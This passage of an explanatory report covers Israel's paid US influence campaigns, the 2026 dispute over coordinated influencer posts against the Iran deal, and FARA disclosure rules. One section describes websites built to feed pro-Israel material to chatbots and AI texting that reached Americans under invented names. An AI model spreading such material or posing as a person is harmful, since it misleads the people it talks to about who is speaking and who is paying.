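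The stated purpose was a nationwide campaign against antisemitism. Parscale's firm promised 100 original pieces of content a month, at least 80% of them for Generation Z, on TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and podcasts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel spends millions to influence US opinion, WSJ reports*. The firm also promised tens of millions of views a month and the "integration of narrative messaging" into Salem Media, a conservative Christian broadcaster where Parscale is chief strategy officer. A Foreign Ministry official told Time that the aim was more political, to stop young conservatives from drifting away from Israel, and Parscale agreed that this was one of the goals. Influencers don't appear in the terms quoted in the press, though a pledge to "amplify" the campaign on social media could cover them.

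Published totals for the contract vary because it grew in stages. Raw Story's *Rattled White House fears ex-aide took millions for op now working against* (2026) described an amendment that raised it from $6 million to $9 million. But by the time of a filing that The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (2026) covered in May, Clock Tower X had already received more than $15 million, so the $9 million was probably added to the first $6 million. In June, Clock Tower X (2026) filed a new agreement with Havas for $4.5 million a month from April to October, or $31.5 million. The three sums add up to $46.5 million, which is the total in Democracy Now!'s *Trump’s Former Campaign Manager Working to Influence How AI Chatbots Talk* (2026) and fits the Journal's "more than $45 million".

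The new agreement tripled the original monthly rate, but it is dated 2 June, 15 days before the deal with Iran, so the increase can't have been a reaction to the deal itself. Parscale also described the work in the same terms as before. Havas labelled every instalment "Digital Advertising". Its order for Yoav Davis two years earlier had a separate heading for influencer costs, which is a slight reason to think this money was for something other than influencers. But the label is broad enough to cover sponsored posts.

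### Texts, websites and Salem Media

Much of the known work did not involve influencers. By mid-May, the AI company SparkFire had received $6.5 million to text with Americans under names such as Emma and John. It did so on behalf of "Friends for Peace", a group that doesn't seem to exist as a legal entity. Parscale's team also built nine websites to supply pro-Israel material to chatbots such as ChatGPT, according to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign*. The team said this was working but gave no data, and when Axios tried a search on ChatGPT, the answer cited none of the sites.

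The Intercept traced $13 million that Clock Tower X had passed on to other companies. About $6 million went to SparkFire, and just under $5 million to Portman Road Strategies, a firm run by the Republican strategist Mike Shields, for media placement, consulting, polling and advertising. Three Tech, a software developer, got almost half a million dollars. The Intercept doesn't name any influencers, or agencies that hire them, among the recipients.

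This partly supports Parscale's account. Clock Tower X filed these figures before the posts against the Iran deal appeared, so they can't show who, if anyone, paid for the posts. They also show only the first recipient of each payment. Nothing suggests that Portman Road hired influencers, but the figures don't include its own spending.

Salem received more than $500,000, about 3% of the first $15 million. Salem and Parscale say that the money bought online advertising and that they don't pay hosts to say anything specific about Israel. Salem's hosts include Hugh Hewitt, Scott Jennings and Lara Trump, the president's daughter-in-law. Salem's chief executive, David Santrella, said the hosts had built their careers by speaking their minds, "not by reading someone else's script". Many of the hosts supported Israel long before Parscale had a contract, and no published record shows a payment to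 any of them.

The "integration" promised in the contract sounds like more than advertising. Parscale was spending Israel's money at Salem, where he was a senior executive, and hosts could know he worked for Israel without being given a script. Salem's vice president for communications also registered as an agent for Israel in October 2025, a month after taking her post. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, asked how a registered foreign agent could be running the second-largest conservative talk network. Parscale isn't Salem's chief executive, and Bannon's own podcast competes for much the same audience, but Bannon had identified a real conflict of interest.

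### What Time reported

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in late February 2026, and a ceasefire took effect on 8 April. On 17 June the US and Iran reached a memorandum of understanding to end the war, which many news reports also call a ceasefire. Critics in the US and Israel said the memorandum didn't curb Iran's missiles or offer a clear way to dismantle its nuclear facilities. Netanyahu opposed the memorandum but kept quiet in public and hoped it would collapse, according to Axios' *Netanyahu confronts Vance over his criticism of Israeli government* (2026).

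Time published its article, by the correspondent Eric Cortellessa, on 13 July. Ynetnews, Ynet's English-language site, summarised it in detail. After the deal, a senior US official monitoring online reactions noticed that several pro-Trump influencers had posted nearly identical criticism of the agreement and of Trump's policy. The official reviewed the posts and concluded that at least some of the activity was coordinated.

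Three people familiar with Parscale's campaign described a network of firms that he oversaw, owned or had created, according to a passage from the article quoted by Common Dreams. They said conservative influencers received "suggested language" for posts through private group chats and were paid according to how many people saw the posts and responded to them.

Ynetnews names only one influencer from the article, Eyal Yakoby, who is active on X. Yakoby said he had received money to combat antisemitism online, but never to promote views he didn't already hold. He told Time that the arrangement was "more like a collaboration" than having an agency. His statements don't show that he wrote any of the posts against the deal, and Ynetnews doesn't say who paid him. Combating antisemitism is also the official purpose of Clock Tower X's contract, but private donors pay for similar work.

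Time therefore had evidence of a paid network and, separately, a group of suspicious posts. To connect them, it would have needed something like a post that matched a message in one of the chats, or a payment to someone who posted. The detailed summaries of the article don't mention either of these, or any instruction from Israel. They also don't quote the posts, so their readers can't judge how similar the posts were.

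The evidence connecting Parscale to the posts comes mainly from officials who spoke anonymously. One suspected that he was behind an effort to undermine the deal. A senior intelligence official spoke of "American influencers who are being paid by a foreign country" to build pressure on Trump and those around him. This official may have seen evidence that journalists had not. But both officials worked for an administration whose policy was under attack, and it was more comfortable to blame a foreign campaign than to accept that the administration's own supporters opposed the policy. According to Raw Story, a White House spokesperson declined to comment and said they were unaware of the campaign.

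An Israeli official had a different complaint about Parscale, telling Time that Israel's image had only got worse despite all the money. "He was supposed to make things better," the official said. The complaint is not evidence of who organised the posts.

### Parscale's denial and Influenceable

Parscale told Time that he had never funded or joined any effort to undermine Trump, and that anonymous officials were making him "the bogeyman". He also thought it was ridiculous to treat every pro-Israel voice as part of a campaign. He said that suggesting he had to pay Trump's supporters to back Israel was "like suggesting I have to pay the sun to rise".

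The Journal reported that Parscale was an investor in a company that pays social media personalities for posts. Ynet spells its name "Influentable", but this is almost certainly Influenceable. The Texas Tribune (2023) linked that company to Parscale and to Tim Dunn, a Texas oil billionaire and major Trump donor. A Republican state legislator told the newspaper that companies like it create "manufactured outrage", and wanted stricter disclosure rules. Another of Parscale's companies, Campaign Nucleus, advertised that it could amplify posts by "anti-woke" influencers, according to an Associated Press review carried by Fortune (2024).

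Parscale was therefore well placed to organise influencers, but he told the Journal that he had hired none for Israel. Israel National News reports that he also denied using money from the Israeli contract to pay influencers. None of the summaries of Time's article identifies Influenceable as the company behind the group chats.

Parscale's denials are compatible with much of what Time's three sources described. Influenceable or another company in the network could have used a private donor's money to pay people to defend Israel. In that case, influencers in his circle would have been earning money from pro-Israel posts, as the sources said, even though Israel hired none through him. The intelligence official's claim about a foreign country would be wrong or would apply to someone else.

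Parscale gave a broader answer on 16 July in the Washington Examiner's *Brad Parscale pushes back on Vance’s claim of Israeli influence campaign*. He said that everything he had done was public through his FARA filings and that there wasn't "a single shred of evidence" that he had acted against the administration. The filings can support the first claim only for his work for Israel. If Influenceable ran a campaign for an American client, it wouldn't appear in them.

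### Vance's accusation

Vance had led the talks with Iran and was the deal's main defender. In an episode of Joe Rogan's podcast released on 15 July, he described a "very discreet, extremely well-funded campaign" to derail the negotiations. He recommended Time's article, which he said named people paid by a former Trump campaign official. He said this official had received money from "certain elements within the Israeli government". He also said many of the people paid were attacking him dishonestly, and the Jerusalem Post quotes him as telling them to "go to hell".

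He didn't name Parscale or Clock Tower X. When Rogan asked how people were attacking him, he mentioned social media posts and leaks to reporters. He said some critics had accused him of working under Qatar's influence or taking orders from the broadcaster Tucker Carlson.

Vance stated as fact what Time had reported as some officials' suspicion, as Israel National News also points out. The phrase "certain elements" is also misleading if it refers to Clock Tower X, which had an ordinary government advertising contract signed about five months before the war began. Israel could have redirected the work later, but it didn't hire Parscale to block a deal that nobody had yet negotiated.

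More generally, the vice president said he knew "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that people in the Israeli government were trying to turn Americans against the deal so that the war would continue. This deserves some weight because he sees intelligence that the public doesn't, but the only evidence he offered in public was the magazine article. He also said that many Israeli officials liked the peace process, and he called Israel's ambassador in Washington "a really good guy". Attempts to influence the United States didn't bother him unless American leaders let them affect their judgement.

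Others used the accusation for their own purposes. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman and a critic of both Israel and the administration, told the Washington Examiner that Israel paid influencers to go after its opponents, and that Vance was getting "a taste" of what Massie had been through. Massie also thought Vance was trying to distance himself from an unpopular policy before the 2028 election. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, cited the Time report as proof of an Israeli campaign to draw Washington into the war, which is a different charge from trying to prolong it. Vance rejected the idea that Israel had drawn Washington in and said Trump had decided on the strikes independently.

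Israel said little publicly in response. The prime minister's office did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Reuters' *Vance says some in Israeli government sought to sway US on Iran* (2026). Netanyahu raised Vance's criticism when the two met alone at Blair House in Washington on 28 July, after the agreement with Iran had collapsed. An Israeli official told Axios that the conversation was "frank and candid", while one US official called it cordial. Neither official is reported to have said whether the two men discussed paid influencers.

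### Why the posts might have matched

Pro-Trump commentators had their own reasons to attack the deal. Media Matters (2026), a left-leaning monitoring group, reported on 19 June, two days after the agreement, that the deal was deepening a split in pro-Trump media and that some figures were already blaming Vance. Those critics included television commentators with no known link to Parscale. Their own objections to the deal explain why so many people criticized it at the same time, but not why several used nearly the same words.

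Copying could account for the wording. Influencers follow each other closely, and a line that does well for one can turn up on a dozen accounts within hours. The official who examined the posts evidently didn't think copying was enough to explain it, but hasn't published the reasoning. The timing of the posts would be a useful clue, because copying should produce an original followed by imitations, while people working from the same message are more likely to post at about the same time.

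The group chats described to Time would explain the similarity more directly. But politicians and advocacy groups often send talking points to sympathetic commentators without paying them. Axios reported that Vance believed Netanyahu was using associates and friendly media in Israel and the US to attack him. Such allies could spread the same message without anyone paying for a post.

Some people were already suspicious of the posts before Time's article. Raw Story's *Trump social media guru whines as 'hysterical' influencers turn on president* (2026) reported on 6 July that Alex Bruesewitz, a social media adviser to Trump, was upset because the online argument about the deal looked manufactured. Raw Story says he has a reputation for manufacturing support for Trump, so he knows how this is done, but he also had an obvious reason to doubt that the president's own followers were angry.

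#### Clock Tower X's own messages about Iran

Parscale's firm, Clock Tower X, had been making Israel's case on Iran. In *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran*, Shaw (2026) found that the firm's websites began publishing a coordinated series of articles about the war within days of the first strikes. On 22 April, two weeks after the ceasefire, the firm was sending emails from "The Truth about Iran" that called the danger "real" and promised more updates (Clock Tower X, 2026). Its text messages also asked Americans how they thought peace talks with Iran would affect global security.

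The description of the contract as a campaign against antisemitism is therefore incomplete. But the April emails were very different from unlabelled posts attacking Trump's policy. They carried the notice required by FARA, and they presented a hard line on Iran as a way to keep America safe, soon after Trump stopped fighting the country. Still, they show that the firm already had arguments about Iran that an influencer could have used in June.

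An Israeli order to attack the deal would also have been very risky. Israel hired Parscale partly because people saw him as close to Trump, according to Time, and Netanyahu was avoiding a public fight with the president. If they had campaigned against the White House, Parscale could have lost his connections and Israel its most important ally. It is easier to imagine influencers already paid to defend Israel turning against the deal on their own, or with wording from someone lower in the network. Some of Time's sources had a similar worry, that a campaign to keep young conservatives on Israel's side had "evolved" into one that clashed with Trump's interests.

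If the official described the posts accurately, their wording seems more likely to have come from a shared source than to have matched by chance. That source could have been a paid group chat, an unpaid one or another influencer's post. For Israel to have paid for these posts, the influencers must also have been paid to write them, and the money must have come from the Israeli contract. So far, only anonymous sources support those two claims.

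### Filings since July

Clock Tower X kept working through the controversy. On 28 July the firm filed posts from its Cognitura accounts about Hamas and a woman convicted of a 1969 bombing in Jerusalem, and an article disputing that Israel was blocking food from entering Gaza (Clock Tower X, 2026). All of it came from the firm's own brands and carried the FARA notice. The filing includes no posts by outside influencers and nothing about the Iran deal, but it covers only a couple of days and dates from after the worst of the dispute. Three days later, the registration of a part-time graphic designer working for the firm listed the same purpose as before, a campaign against antisemitism.

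News coverage in the autumn didn't report any change in the contract's value. On 2 October, YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026) still gave the same total. The last instalment in the June agreement was for October, and no extension was known as of early December. The most recent known registration for a similar campaign is Starboard's, dated 28 October, which Shaw reported.

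No filing made public so far lists a payment from Clock Tower X to an influencer or to Influenceable. Clock Tower X's most relevant six-monthly statement is the one covering June 2026, when the posts appeared. It could show whether the firm paid an influencer company directly. If the money went through a subcontractor, the statement might list only the subcontractor.

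## What influencers had to disclose, and what they did disclose

An American influencer who posts for Israel at a contractor's request very probably has to register under FARA and label the posts, but one who accepts a free trip and then posts whatever they like probably doesn't. Few of the people in this campaign have disclosed anything themselves. Yoav Davis of Jews of NY is the only established influencer known to have registered, about 21 months late. No post by an outside influencer is known to carry the FARA notice.

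### The legal test

The Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated in July 2026, set out a two-part test. First, a person must act as the agent of a "foreign principal", such as a foreign government, or act at its order or request or under its direction or control. Second, the person must do certain kinds of work in the United States, including political persuasion, acting as a publicity agent or public relations counsel, and handing out money or other things of value.

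Under the text of the Act published by GovInfo, a person can also be an agent by acting at the request of someone whose activities a foreign principal finances "in whole or in major part". An influencer who dealt only with Bridges Partners and never spoke to an Israeli official could therefore still be an agent. Havas's German unit itself counts as a foreign principal, because the definition includes any company organised abroad.

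The hardest word to interpret in the test is "request". According to Covington's *FARA* (2026), a guide by a Washington law firm, it seems to go well beyond the usual legal idea of an agent, and the one court decision that touches on it gives little practical help. The Justice Department has said it looks for "tasking", meaning that the foreign principal gave the agent a job to do. When Netanyahu met 20 influencers in New York, he asked them for help in fighting back online, which is literally a request from the head of a foreign government. But no one has reported that he set them a task, and a general appeal probably isn't enough.

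Everything-PR's *DOJ FARA Warning* (2026) cites the law firm Paul Hastings, which stresses that neither foreign funding alone nor agreement with a foreign government creates a duty to register. The duty depends on who asked for the activity, who controls it and how it is financed.

An influencer who took a job might have to register even if the content avoided politics. In October 2024 the Justice Department told the American subsidiary of a foreign state media company to register, although the subsidiary had promised "non-political, cultural and educational programming". According to Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026), one reason was that the foreign government used the parent company for its "strategic goals". By the same reasoning, a paid video about food in Tel Aviv could require registration if it was part of the Foreign Ministry's campaign.

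#### Possible exemptions

Anyone who relies on an exemption has to show that it applies. Three might look useful to an influencer.

The commercial exemption covers private, nonpolitical work that furthers a foreign client's trade. A related clause, in GovInfo's version of the law, covers "other activities not serving predominantly a foreign interest". An influencer could invoke this clause by arguing that the posts mainly served American Jews or Christians. But the Department of Justice doesn't accept either exemption if a foreign government directs the work or the work directly promotes that government's public or political interests. The Esther Project's client was a foreign ministry, so that argument would be hard to make.

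Evangelicals such as Matt Brown or the Rouses might want to claim the exemption for religious work, but it doesn't cover anyone who also engages in political activity for the foreign client. Show Faith by Works evidently didn't want to rely on this exemption, since it registered and put the FARA notice on its Bible course.

The Act also excludes genuine news organisations, unless a foreign principal, or an agent required to register, subsidises or finances them, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile. The exclusion might help Davis, because Jews of NY calls itself a "publication", but an $8,000 fee for promotion could raise doubt about whether it qualifies. An ordinary advertisement would not, because the exclusion allows outlets to sell advertising.

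The Act has an exemption for governments whose defence the president considers vital to that of the United States, but no government currently has that status, so allies get no special exemption.

Arnold & Porter's *The FARA Bar Meets for ACI's 7th National Forum on FARA* (2025) reports that conference participants complained that advertisers and influencers lacked clear guidance on one of the exemptions and on how FARA applies to social media. Arnold & Porter has itself been registered to work for Israel. The uncertainty matters most in borderline cases, which do not include a person hired to make pro-Israel videos for Americans.

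#### The notice on posts

The FARA notice has set wording that begins "This material is distributed by". In a video, it must appear at the start and stay on screen long enough to read. The agent can file copies of social media posts as PDFs.

The notice is awkward on a phone. Clock Tower X's version is 165 characters long, more than half of the 280 that X allows in a standard post. A hashtag such as "#ad" is easier to fit, but it doesn't identify Israel and would not satisfy FARA.

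### Consumer law and platform labels

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has separate rules on hidden sponsorship. Its Endorsement Guides, revised in 2023, call for clear disclosure of a "material connection" with an advertiser if it could affect how people judge an endorsement and they wouldn't expect it. The connection need not involve cash. In one example from the FTC's staff guidance, a company flies a blogger to a product launch and pays for the hotel. The blogger should mention the free travel when writing about the launch, even if the company never asked for a post.

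The FTC is therefore stricter than FARA on free trips, but its guides are about endorsing a product, a term that includes services, brands, companies and industries. They could apply to a guest who recommends a Tel Aviv hotel after a sponsored visit, but probably not when the same guest defends the war in Gaza, because the guest isn't selling anything and the FTC's authority is over commerce. The guides would also be unlikely to cover James Maslow's post in support of Israel's war with Iran, whoever paid for his trip.

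The platforms have their own disclosure rules. Instagram tells creators to use its "paid partnership" label when a business partner has given them something of value in exchange for content, and YouTube has a box to tick for paid promotion. These labels can apply to messages that don't promote a product. TikTok bans paid political content, including posts that creators are paid to make, so a label wouldn't make such a post acceptable there. The platforms' rules don't clearly cover a guest who gets a free flight with no obligation to post, because it is hard to say that the host bought any content.

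A platform label is also less informative than a FARA notice. It shows the partner the creator tagged, which could be a marketing company followers have never heard of, and it creates no public file containing the contract. It would still be better than no disclosure. Responsible Statecraft searched for Esther Project posts by their FARA notice, so it could have missed influencers who used only a platform label.

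### The complaint of November 2025

The Quincy Institute and Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wrote to John Eisenberg, head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, about the Esther Project's influencers. In the letter, which Public Citizen published, they described Bridges Partners' contract and pointed out that none of the influencers had registered. The only individual listed on the contract was Uri Steinberg.

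The letter argued that the influencers were agents because Israel directed and paid them to make content meant to change American opinion, and that they had broken the law by not registering within ten days. The groups also argued that Bridges Partners had committed a separate violation by not naming the influencers.

They asked the department only to make Bridges Partners amend its filings to include the influencers' names, addresses and contracts. They did not ask for prosecutions or fines, or even for an order that the influencers register. Cleveland-Stout's *Groups demand Israeli influencers register as foreign agents* made the request sound broader than it was. He works for the Quincy Institute, which co-signed the letter.

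The groups had a stronger legal argument available than the one they made. Their summary of the test left out the clause about people financed by a foreign government. That clause fits Bridges Partners, and under it the groups would not have had to prove that Israel itself directed anyone. Their factual evidence was weaker, because they relied on a contract that described what was supposed to happen and did not identify any influencer or post.

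According to Cleveland-Stout, the Foreign Ministry told Haaretz that claims of an agreement with another contractor, Show Faith by Works, on geofencing and payments to influencers were false. The plan that the firm filed included both, but the firm dropped the geofencing, and no payment to influencers has turned up. Bridges Partners could in principle make a similar denial, but it had already received money for recruiting influencers.

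#### "I was only a consultant"

Brown, Mark Forrester and several others received consulting fees from Bridges Partners, but no one has shown that they posted anything in return. If they didn't, they had no posts to label, but they might still have had to register under FARA, which also covers public relations advisers and political consultants. Davis registered for his contract with L.D.R.S Group to manage other influencers, although he described that work as nonpolitical.

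It is harder to say whether a consultant paid a small fee for a conversation about church audiences would have to register. That would depend on what the consultant knew about the client and whether the advice was about promoting Israel to Americans. Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute also mentioned knowledge when he discussed the influencers. He told Responsible Statecraft that if they were "knowingly" taking Israeli government money to make content for the government, it was "not at all clear" why they wouldn't have to register.

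#### "I only went on a trip"

This is a good answer for most guests. The public accounts of the Israel365 trip mention hotels, meals and meetings, but no promise to post. Lance Johnston changed his opinion about weapons for Israel in exactly the way the organisers wanted, but that doesn't count as performing a task. The answer would be much weaker if an organiser had set a number of posts or supplied the wording. The army's demand to clear footage from Gaza was a form of control because it gave the army a veto for security reasons, but it did not oblige anyone to publish.

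The organisers are in a different position from their guests. In another opinion from October 2024, the Justice Department considered an American nonprofit that was planning a conference abroad with a foreign organisation and would pay for American policymakers and journalists to attend. According to Mayer Brown, the department decided that paying for their travel and accommodation counted as dispensing things of value for a foreign principal, and that the nonprofit had to register. These opinions apply only to the facts submitted, but Israel365's trip looks similar. Israel365's best defence is probably that it came up with the trip on its own, before the ministry agreed to fund it.

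Eagles' Wings has a weaker case against registering. The ministry set aside part of the group's grant for a week of lobbying, which reached more than 100 congressional offices in 2026, according to the Quincy Institute. The group's talking points called for funding to strengthen Israel's ability to defend itself. Craig Holman of Public Citizen said that Eagles' Wings should register and declare what the money was for. The group may well have lobbied for Israel without the grant, but it accepted a foreign government's money specifically for lobbying, which makes it hard to present the work as entirely its own.

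#### "The contractor has already registered"

This is the weakest of the three replies. The Department of Justice requires a short form from every employee and agent of a registered firm who works to further the foreign client's interests, except clerical and similar staff. The influencers could have filed short forms under Bridges Partners' registration, as Hai Tran did under Piro's, without needing a full registration of their own.

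Other people in the campaign have filed foreign-agent forms, including some with good reasons to avoid publicity. EconoTimes' *DOJ Lists Foreign-Agent Forms for Workers Drop Site Links to Rogers* reports that two people whom Drop Site News linked to the Republican Mike Rogers' Senate campaign in Michigan filed forms for Clock Tower X's project. The public can also look up the registration of the firm's part-time graphic designer. It would be odd to require registration from the designer of a post but not from the person who presented it to a million followers.

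Bridges Partners' own paperwork also seemed incomplete when the two groups complained. Yair Levi owned half the company but was not listed as an agent on the contract. If he was working on the campaign, he should have filed a short form too.

#### No public answer

The Justice Department has not responded publicly to the complaint and may never do so. Its FARA Unit keeps investigations confidential and doesn't update people who send in information. It can send a private letter of inquiry asking someone to register or explain why they don't have to, so its public silence doesn't show that it ignored the complaint. But none of the influencers had registered by the time of the Quincy Institute's 2026 study.

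### What each group disclosed

| Kind of outreach | Who registered | What they filed | Recipients named? | FARA notice on posts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity spokespeople | Show Faith by Works and nine individuals | Plan, budget and accounts | Possible spokespeople named; no payment to any of them | No celebrity posts known |
| Esther Project | Bridges Partners and Steinberg | Budget, invoices and early expenses | Some consultants and suppliers; no influencers | None found |
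| Yoav Davis's contracts | Davis's company, in October 2025 | Two agreements | Davis, but not the influencers he was to manage | None reported |
| Payment to the Rouses' company | Payer not identified | A $4,500 payment, described in three words | Yes | No sponsored post identified |
| Sponsored trips | Eagles' Wings has not; no registration known for Israel365 | Nothing known under FARA; contracts appear in Israeli records | Some guests, mostly by the press | None reported |
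| Army visits and Netanyahu's meetings | None known | Nothing known | Some guests, by the press | None reported |
| Alleged posts against the Iran deal | Clock Tower X, for its other work | No payment to an influencer | One influencer, by Time | Posts not published |
| Clock Tower X's own websites and emails | The firm and its staff | Contracts, accounts and copies of material | Companies it paid | Yes, on the copies it filed |

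An empty cell isn't necessarily a violation. Most guests probably didn't have to file anything, and the celebrities on Show Faith by Works' slide certainly didn't. The Esther Project has the clearest gap, because Israel was paying for work that would normally require both a short form and a notice.

Clock Tower X's websites show that labelling is feasible. On 11 August 2026 the firm filed *The Business Case for Israel* (2026), an article that its site Econora had published the day before. Econora is presented as a site about economic partnership, and the article encourages readers to think of Israel as an investment. A notice at the bottom names Clock Tower X and the State of Israel. Readers who don't reach the end could miss it, though the filed version also has a copy near the top.

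The same filing contains an article from FactSignal, another of the firm's sites, about criticism of Israel that turns into antisemitism. According to the article, it is legitimate to question whether a nonprofit reveals its donors or a journalist has a conflict of interest, if the questions rest on evidence. That standard is reasonable, and it would also cover questions about influencers who take money from Israel.

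Clock Tower X has labelled much of its material, but apparently not its text messages, which looked most like personal conversation and reached Americans under names such as Friends for Peace. A lawyer who specialises in FARA told Responsible Statecraft that the messages should have carried a disclaimer saying they were part of an Israeli campaign. In both text messages and influencers' posts, a disclaimer spoils the impression that one person is simply talking to another.

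### Why Israel once avoided registration

Israeli officials worried about FARA long before this campaign, according to emails and legal memos that hackers leaked from Israel's justice ministry. Journalists described the documents in a joint investigation with The Guardian, which ZNetwork republished. Amnesty International's security lab could not verify the emails cryptographically because the hackers had removed some of the data. But it found the files consistent with a real hack, and a sample of documents showed no obvious tampering.

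The memos concern a government-backed group that fought the boycott movement against Israel, funded American organisations and later became Voices of Israel. A July 2018 memo warned that registration would damage the reputation of several of these organisations and burden them with paperwork, including the duty to label "propaganda" and file copies of it. Another memo noted that donors didn't want to give to registered groups.

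The legal advisers suggested sending the money through a new American nonprofit. Israel would not formally manage it, but Liat Glazer, an adviser at the Ministry of Strategic Affairs, wrote that "we will have means of supervision and management". These included grants and "oral meetings and updates". The officials were concerned that Israel would have less control and that people might recognise the nonprofit as an attempt to get around FARA. The memos don't establish that anyone carried out this plan.

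Several American Jewish organisations turned down the group's money in 2018 because of FARA, The Forward reported at the time. Glazer wrote in 2019 that the Justice Department had already made requests of some pro-Israel groups. Israel hired a Washington law firm, Sandler Reiff, to study the risks. Glazer wanted even this kept secret because news of it could suggest that Israel was interfering in American affairs.

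By 2025, Israel was using contractors that had much less to lose from registering. Bridges Partners and Show Faith by Works were only a few months old and had no donors to scare away. Their registration let Israel set the message and pay for it openly, which it could not easily do through an independent charity. But influencers now have much the same reason to avoid registering that American charities had in 2018, because their followers may leave if they see a foreign government's name on a post.

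### How likely enforcement is

A wilful violation of FARA carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. The Justice Department can also ask a court to order someone to register or correct a filing. An influencer who took a few thousand dollars from a contractor for a US ally is far more likely to face a letter or a court order than a criminal charge.

On her first day in office in February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal FARA charges only for conduct resembling "more traditional espionage by foreign government actors", and to focus on civil enforcement and guidance. King & Spalding's *Trump's DOJ Rolls Back Enforcement of the Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2025) pointed out that, read literally, this might rule out charges over influence campaigns, which spread information within the country rather than take it out. In July 2025 prosecutors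 cited the policy when they dropped the foreign-agent charges against Congressman Henry Cuellar.

Prosecutors have not dropped every case. A Miami jury convicted the former congressman David Rivera and an associate of FARA offences on 1 May 2026, according to FARA.us, a legal information site. The associate, a political consultant, got five years in prison, according to Law360's *Political Consultant Gets 5 Years In Venezuela FARA Case*. But that case involved a $50 million contract with a unit of Venezuela's state oil company, so it is little guide to how prosecutors would treat a small payment for a video.

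The prosecution of Sue Mi Terry, a former CIA analyst accused of working for South Korea, is more relevant to a friendly country like Israel. Terry complained that prosecutors had singled her out for alleged work for a close ally. The Justice Department replied that FARA applies to undisclosed work for any foreign client, not just those from hostile states. It has since deferred the prosecution. The 2018 Israeli memo had noted that the United States used to apply FARA to "countries hostile to the US", but under the department's argument in this case, being an ally gives Israel little formal protection.

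The closest precedent for paid influencers is a case in which prosecutors accused two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT of secretly putting nearly $10 million into a Tennessee company that hired American online commentators. FARA.us' *Two Employees of Russian State-Controlled Media Outlet Indicted* describes almost 2,000 videos with 16 million views on YouTube alone. Prosecutors charged the two employees, whom they accused of hiding the money's source, but not the commentators. Bridges Partners, by contrast, told the Justice Department whom it was working for, which makes a similar criminal case hard to imagine.

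#### The September 2026 warning

On 16 September 2026 the Justice Department issued a press release reminding the public that unregistered foreign agents could face civil or criminal penalties. According to *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026), by the Washington law firm Wiley, the release warned about "undisclosed agents, intermediaries, false affiliations, covert funding" and invited people to report hidden foreign control. Wiley thought more enforcement might follow, as did Covington on its blog, Inside Political Law.

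An influencer who did not disclose would fit that description quite well, but the department named nobody and singled out public demonstrations in the release. A year earlier, the president had directed investigators in a memorandum to look for FARA violations by nongovernmental organisations and by Americans with close foreign ties, as part of a campaign against political violence. Protest groups therefore seem a more likely target than people who make pro-Israel videos.

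New regulations could make a bigger difference to influencers. In August 2026 the Justice Department said it was considering a final rule that would give "requested clarity on labeling digital media", according to Covington's *DOJ Signals it will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026). If the rule allowed a shorter notice for social media, influencers would have one less practical excuse for leaving it out. FARA.us' *Final Rules (Finally)?* notes that the department hasn't said when it will decide.

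#### Congress

No bill or congressional investigation aimed at Israel's paid influencers was public by early December 2026. Members of Congress have focused more on nonprofits and China. *Congressional Spotlight on FARA*, another alert from Wiley, describes a hearing where witnesses called for stronger enforcement against nonprofits, and a February 2026 letter in which Senator Josh Hawley asked the department to examine the funding of certain political activities. It also covers the FRONT Act, a 2025 bill that would require some tax-exempt organisations to register if they take money from a "foreign country of concern". State laws that use this term usually apply it to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. If Congress defined it the same way, a charity that flew influencers to Israel with the Foreign Ministry's money would have no new duty to register.
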